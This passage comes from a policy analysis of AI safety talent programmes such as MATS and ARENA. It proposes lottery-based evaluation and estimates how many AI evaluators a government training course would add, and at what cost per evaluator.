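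Her criticism prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good's bootcamps have each cost about €30,000 for 20 people, which is less than the cost of one additional MATS fellow. The organization has promised to try a comparison group for its next class.

### A lottery among near-equals

Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one, 18 months later. The data already exist, and programmes wouldn't have to change how they select people. Most classes are too small for this to work in a single programme, so several would have to pool their records, with applicants' consent or another legal basis. But those who missed out would still be slightly weaker on average, or mentors would have seen something in the others that the scores didn't record.

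A small lottery would remove that doubt. In each round, 40 MATS mentors could each name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for their last place, and a coin toss would decide between them. Mentors would still work only with people they had chosen. After three rounds, or one year, there would be 120 winners and 120 very similar losers. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers were working full time on AI safety 18 months later, that 20-point gap would be about three times its standard error. ARENA could allocate perhaps 15 places a round this way, which would give a standard error of about 18 points, so it would have to pool results with other programmes or wait several years.

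Following both groups for longer would show whether the fellowship adds people to the field or brings them in sooner. Here is an invented result:

| Working full time on AI safety | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| After 18 months | 60% | 40% |
| After 3 years | 65% | 62% |

Most of the applicants who missed out in this example eventually entered the field anyway, so MATS mainly saved time. Kidd could count that as a success, because he expects advanced AI within a few years. A government building a permanent inspectorate would care more about the second row.

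Many applicants who lost the lottery would join another fellowship, so it would compare MATS with their next best option, not with no training. It would also measure the effect only on people at the margin of acceptance, because the strongest fellows would not be in the lottery. That estimate would help a donor decide whether to fund 20 more places, but it would be of little use for judging whether the whole programme was worth starting.

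Kidd's main objection is that MATS would have to wait 6 to 18 months for the results, when he thinks every round matters. He also worries that a slightly worse choice of fellows would waste the best mentors' time. How much worse the choice would be depends on how well people can rank applicants near the cut-off, and the evidence suggests they can't do this very well. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and rated them again later. The average barely moved, but individual ratings shifted by about 1.4 points out of 10, and one of the two who did best had at first seemed below average. Choosing at random between two applicants whom a mentor can't tell apart would barely worsen the selection.

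Some people think it unfair to leave a career to chance. A participant in the same discussion suggested giving applicants who lost the draw a certificate saying that they had passed the selection. That would be kinder and would make the experiment more informative. If MATS gave the certificate to a random half of these applicants, and they found jobs much more easily than the other half, then part of the program's value comes from its screening, which MATS could provide for far less than $40,800 a person.

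Choosing fellows by lottery from the applicants cannot show whether an employer would otherwise have filled a post with someone equally good. To find that out, evaluators have to ask hiring managers, when they appoint a fellow, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.

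## How many evaluators would a short course add?

No AI safety programme has run such a lottery, so a forecast for a government course has to borrow its rates from programmes that mostly taught other subjects. Their placement figures are not directly comparable, because each programme counted different jobs and different people:

| Programme | Length | Selectivity | Completion | Placement | Evidence | What limited the result |
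|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIA vouchers | Mostly under 8 months | Eligible job seekers | About 80% | 41% of those who trained for an occupation | Lottery | Most would have trained anyway |
| Per Scholas | 15 weeks | About 1 in 5 applicants qualified | 78% | 60% of those offered a place, control group 18% | Two lotteries | Hard to copy elsewhere |
| Pell short courses | About 11 weeks | Interested low-income students | 47% of those offered a grant, control group 38% | No gain in jobs or pay | Lottery | Most would have trained anyway |
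| England's digital bootcamps | Up to 16 weeks | Mostly open | 65% | 31% of starters, including better roles | Provider records | Few vacancies for beginners |
| VET TEC | Mostly under 4 months | Eligible veterans | 81% | 36% of starters | Provider records | Weaker technology hiring |
| Upskill in Cyber | 10 weeks | 12% of applicants took part | 69% passed both exams | 18% of starters within two months | No comparison group | Low pay in first jobs |
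| Reskilling Academy, first class | 3 months | 2% of applicants | Most passed both exams | None | One small class | Pay grades and lack of experience |
| CyberCorps | Up to 3 years | Universities choose | 97% | 88% of graduates | Agency records | Hiring freeze |
| BlueDot, 2022 | Part-time | 76% of applicants got an offer | Not recorded | 36% of those offered a place | Search for alumni | Most already planned it |
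| ARENA 8.0 | 5 weeks | 5% of applicants | 96% | 23% of finishers | Self-reports | All had the job beforehand |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, often extended | 4% of applicants | – | 78% of alumni who replied | Self-reports | Good mentors are scarce |

### What the successful programmes share

Per Scholas, Year Up and Project QUEST have the strongest evidence of success, because each raised pay in a trial that allocated places by lottery. Their staff knew before anyone enrolled which jobs they were preparing people for and which employers might hire them. They also screened applicants and helped graduates find a first job. The US Army went further and had posts waiting for its AI technicians. CyberCorps had a similar advantage until 2025, when NASA and other agencies cancelled offers, according to Defense One (2025).

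These programmes differ a lot in other ways. Project QUEST takes up to three years, while Per Scholas takes 15 weeks. Year Up cost about four times as much per person as Per Scholas. Per Scholas also rejects people who would probably do well without it, whereas MATS looks for the strongest applicants.

A high completion rate doesn't ensure success, as the Reskilling Academy's first class shows. Copying the design doesn't ensure it either, since the TechHire programmes also trained people for particular industries but had no measurable effect.

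### The chain of rates

A course loses people at each stage between the first lesson and a lasting addition to the field:

evaluators added = starters × completion rate × share of completers who start an evaluation job × share of them still in evaluation two years later × share who would not have got there anyway × (1 − displacement)

Displacement here is a share of those jobs. The table gives rates for two courses with 1,000 places each, an open one for beginners and a selective one for people who already program. "Measured" rates were counted on real programmes, though never one for AI evaluators. "Judged" rates come from an organisation or reviewer deciding case by case who owed their career to a course. "Assumed" rates are guesses.

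| Rate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, open course | 65%, measured | 70%, measured | 81%, measured |
| Completion, selective course | 69%, measured | 78%, measured | 96%, measured |
| Completers who start an evaluation job, open course | 1%, assumed | 3%, assumed | 10%, assumed |
| Completers who start an evaluation job, selective course | 3%, assumed | 10%, assumed | 21%, measured for cyber security |
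| Still in evaluation after two years | 60%, assumed | 74%, measured | 90%, assumed |
| Would not have got there anyway | 19%, judged | 38%, judged | 70%, measured |
| Displacement | 84%, measured | 50%, assumed | 20%, assumed |

The completion rates come from England's digital bootcamps, VET TEC, Upskill in Cyber, Per Scholas, ARENA and an open online research programme run by EleutherAI, a group that does AI research in public. The EleutherAI programme accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active at the end.

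The placement rate is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has counted how many beginners become evaluators. SANS's *EMEA Impact Report 2025* gives employment rates of 79% and 77% within a year for recent classes on job-focused cyber-security programmes. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* Neither rate suits a large course for evaluators, because cyber security has far more employers than AI evaluation and LASR counts every kind of safety work.

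Job adverts suggest how much skill and experience a beginner would need. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Engineer* with experience of writing scalable Python and enough machine learning to understand recent papers. METR (2026) wants at least eight years of cloud experience for the engineer who will run its testing infrastructure. It also wants a strong software engineer who can spot bugs in records of what a model did, for a post running tests on models (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*). A good programmer might get the *Research Engineer* or *Evaluation Execution* job after a short course, but a beginner almost certainly wouldn't.

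The 74% retention rate is the share of CyberCorps alumni who spent at least two years in their first post. Some had to stay that long because they owed service to the government.

For the share of people who would not have got there anyway, the low figure is BlueDot's own count, 20 of 105 newcomers. The middle figure comes from Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp for Arb Research. They found that 21 of 101 participants first published AI safety research after the camp, and judged that eight of those 21 had plausibly changed career because of it. Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, so the assessment was less independent than most outside reviews. The high figure comes from comparing the two Per Scholas placement rates in the first table.

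The low case for displacement uses the French counselling trial, in which about 2.1 points of a 2.5-point gain came at other people's expense. Evidence from AI safety is very thin. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

### Three evaluators, or eleven

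At the middle rates, 700 of the 1,000 people on the open course finish and 21 start evaluation jobs. Two years later, 16 still work in evaluation, and six of them would not be doing so without the course. Three of those six took jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, so the course adds three evaluators.

England's bootcamps cost about £1,900 per starter in 2022–23, or roughly $2,500 at $1.30 to the pound, and an open course could cost about the same. VET TEC cost $12,900 per enrolment, and $13,000 is a reasonable guess for a selective full-time course.

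| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open course, evaluators added | 0.1 | 3 | 41 |
| Open course, cost of each | $21 million | $850,000 | $61,000 |
| Selective course, evaluators added | 0.4 | 11 | 102 |
| Selective course, cost of each | $34 million | $1.2 million | $130,000 |

The rates are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If they vary independently, a more realistic range is 0.5 to 13 evaluators for the open course and 2 to 33 for the selective one. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because a hiring boom would both raise placement and reduce displacement.

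The open course looks cheaper per added evaluator, but this depends on the price of a place. At Per Scholas's cost of about $8,000 a place, the selective course would cost $730,000 per added evaluator, less than the open one. The calculation also leaves out students' time. Adding $46,000 per student for sixteen weeks of an engineer's lost pay would raise the middle estimate for the selective course to around $5 million per added evaluator.

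Even the middle estimate for the selective course, that 78 people from a single year would start evaluation jobs, depends on the field growing. Auditing the six companies in the White House agreement might take between 36 and 120 posts in total. In the high case, about 200 people would start these jobs.

Holton and Yagudin estimated a much lower cost for AI Safety Camp, $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. They did not adjust for displacement or for people who later leave, and they counted researchers in any area of AI safety. If one in ten of these researchers became an evaluator, 74% stayed and half displaced someone, the midpoint of their range, $21,000, would become about $570,000 per added evaluator, close to the estimates for the two courses.

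### Which rate matters most

Here is how many evaluators the open course would add if one rate moved to its low or high value and the others stayed in the middle:

| Rate that changes | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Completers who start an evaluation job | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Still in evaluation after two years | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Would not have got there anyway | 1.5 | 5.4 |
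| Displacement | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Providers report completion more reliably than any other rate, but it has the least effect on how many evaluators a course adds. Even if everyone finished, the open course would add only about four. England nevertheless paid its bootcamp providers more for a completion than for a job. The share who get an evaluation job has the most effect, and it depends on employers at least as much as on teaching.

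In the United States, the government's own demand is weak. NIST (2026) listed the Frontier Assessment team and the Partnerships team at its AI testing centre as not hiring at the end of September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre tiny and reports that it has no permanent leader. A NIST notice for a research scientist there cites a "severe shortage of candidates", but this is weak evidence of a real shortage, because agencies have to cite a shortage or an urgent need before they can skip the usual competition.

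Training in AI security may be more likely to lead to a job. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, and finds very few programmes that train people for this work. She warns that AI models' hacking ability could change that. If 25% of a selective course's finishers took AI security jobs and the other rates stayed the same, the course would add 27 people instead of 11.

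### Other ways to spend the money

On the middle rates, only about 14 of every 100 people who start an evaluation job are still an addition to the field two years later. Applying the same 14% to other kinds of training gives a rough comparison:

| Use of the money | Cost per person | Share who start an evaluation job | Cost per added evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open course | $2,500 | 2% | $850,000 |
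| Selective course | $13,000 | 8% | $1.2 million |
| Mentored fellowship in evaluation | $41,000–$67,000 | 50%, assumed | $580,000–$960,000 |
| Six-month paid placement | $50,000 | 60%, assumed | $590,000 |
| Service scholarship with a reserved post | $160,000–$194,000 | 88%, from CyberCorps | $1.3–1.6 million |

These costs are too close, and the rates too uncertain, to rank the options. The practical limits differ more.

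Fellowships are getting more expensive. In summer 2026 MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. Its next winter programme offers $19,200 and, for technical projects, up to $48,000 of computing. The estimated cost per additional fellow runs from Kidd's $40,800 to $67,200, and the higher figure excludes housing and staff. The supply of mentors is a tighter limit than money. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. The $13 million that would pay for the selective course would fund about 320 fellowships at Kidd's figure. At MATS's ratio they would need about 270 mentors, probably more than there are senior evaluators with time to spare.

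A paid placement produces useful work while the trainee learns. The AI Security Institute's lowest salary is £65,000, and it adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay, so a six-month placement would cost about £38,000, or $50,000. NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*, a placement in standards research, pays a similar rate of $60,000 to $120,000 a year. If a supervisor earning $300,000 a year spent a fifth of her time on each trainee, the cost per added evaluator would rise to about $950,000.

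Scholarships cost the most per person and take the longest. UMBC, a university in Maryland, received $969,645 for five CyberCorps scholars over three years, about $194,000 each. The 88% placement rate is also optimistic for evaluation jobs unless a testing institute reserves a post for every scholar.

A government could also fund evaluator jobs instead of training. A mid-level job at the AI Security Institute costs about £123,000 ($160,000) a year with pension. If half the people hired this way would have been evaluators elsewhere, two years of work from one added evaluator would cost $640,000. The same two years from a graduate of the open course would cost about $1.2 million, including the graduate's salary. Hiring therefore looks better, as long as enough capable people from other fields apply.

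Raising pay could attract more of them, but it is expensive. METR advertises $286,000 to $503,000 for running evaluations. In February 2026, NIST offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a similar government post, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute offered £57,000 to £62,000 this autumn for a national security post in Cheltenham. An employer that raises pay for recruits usually has to raise it for existing staff too. If an institute with 50 evaluators needed a $30,000 raise to attract five more, it would pay an extra $1.65 million a year, or $330,000 per recruit on top of the salary it offered before the raise. If some of those recruits came from METR, the gain to oversight would be smaller.

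### Benefits outside the formula

Defenders of short courses say the courses also find talent, inform regulators and open the field to more people. The formula includes little or none of this.

The formula counts every evaluator equally, but one exceptional person may be worth many average ones. If one starter in 1,000 became an evaluator worth ten others, and would have had a 38% chance of not becoming one without the course, the open course would gain the equivalent of nearly four evaluators, more than doubling its result. MATS's 2025 alumni survey offers evidence that fellowships help able people get noticed. In it, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, while 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

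But a government may not need a course to find talent. SANS's two-hour test for Upskill in Cyber identified more than twice as many suitable people as the course could take. A government could run a similar test for evaluators and introduce the best candidates to employers for far less than it would cost to teach 1,000 people.

Courses also help people decide whether the work suits them. At ARENA, 18 of 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly, and average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Someone who learns in five weeks that she dislikes evaluation counts as a loss in the formula, even though she has saved herself and an employer a lot of time.

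It also doesn't count people who enter the field sooner because of the course. At the selective course's middle rates, 36 of the 58 people still in evaluation after two years would have got there anyway. If the course brought each of them in six months earlier, and half displaced somebody, the field would gain about nine extra years of work. That is a substantial benefit compared with the 22 years or more that the 11 added evaluators would provide over the same period.

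The formula misses the value of training regulators. If the government gave all 1,000 places to inspectors and policy staff who stayed in their jobs, the course would add no evaluators. But training 50 of them at $2,500 each would cost $125,000, about a seventh of the middle estimate for adding one evaluator through the open course. If even a few of the 50 went on to reject badly designed safety tests, that would probably be a better use of the money.

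The case for widening entry is weaker on the evidence so far. An open course can enrol a more varied group than a fellowship that takes 4% of applicants, but its students still have to get jobs. The Department for Education found that 57% of white starters on England's bootcamps in 2023–24, across all subjects, had a positive outcome, compared with 27% of Black starters. Differences in subject choice may explain part of the gap. A government that wants a more varied group of evaluators would need to check who gets hired as well as who enrols.
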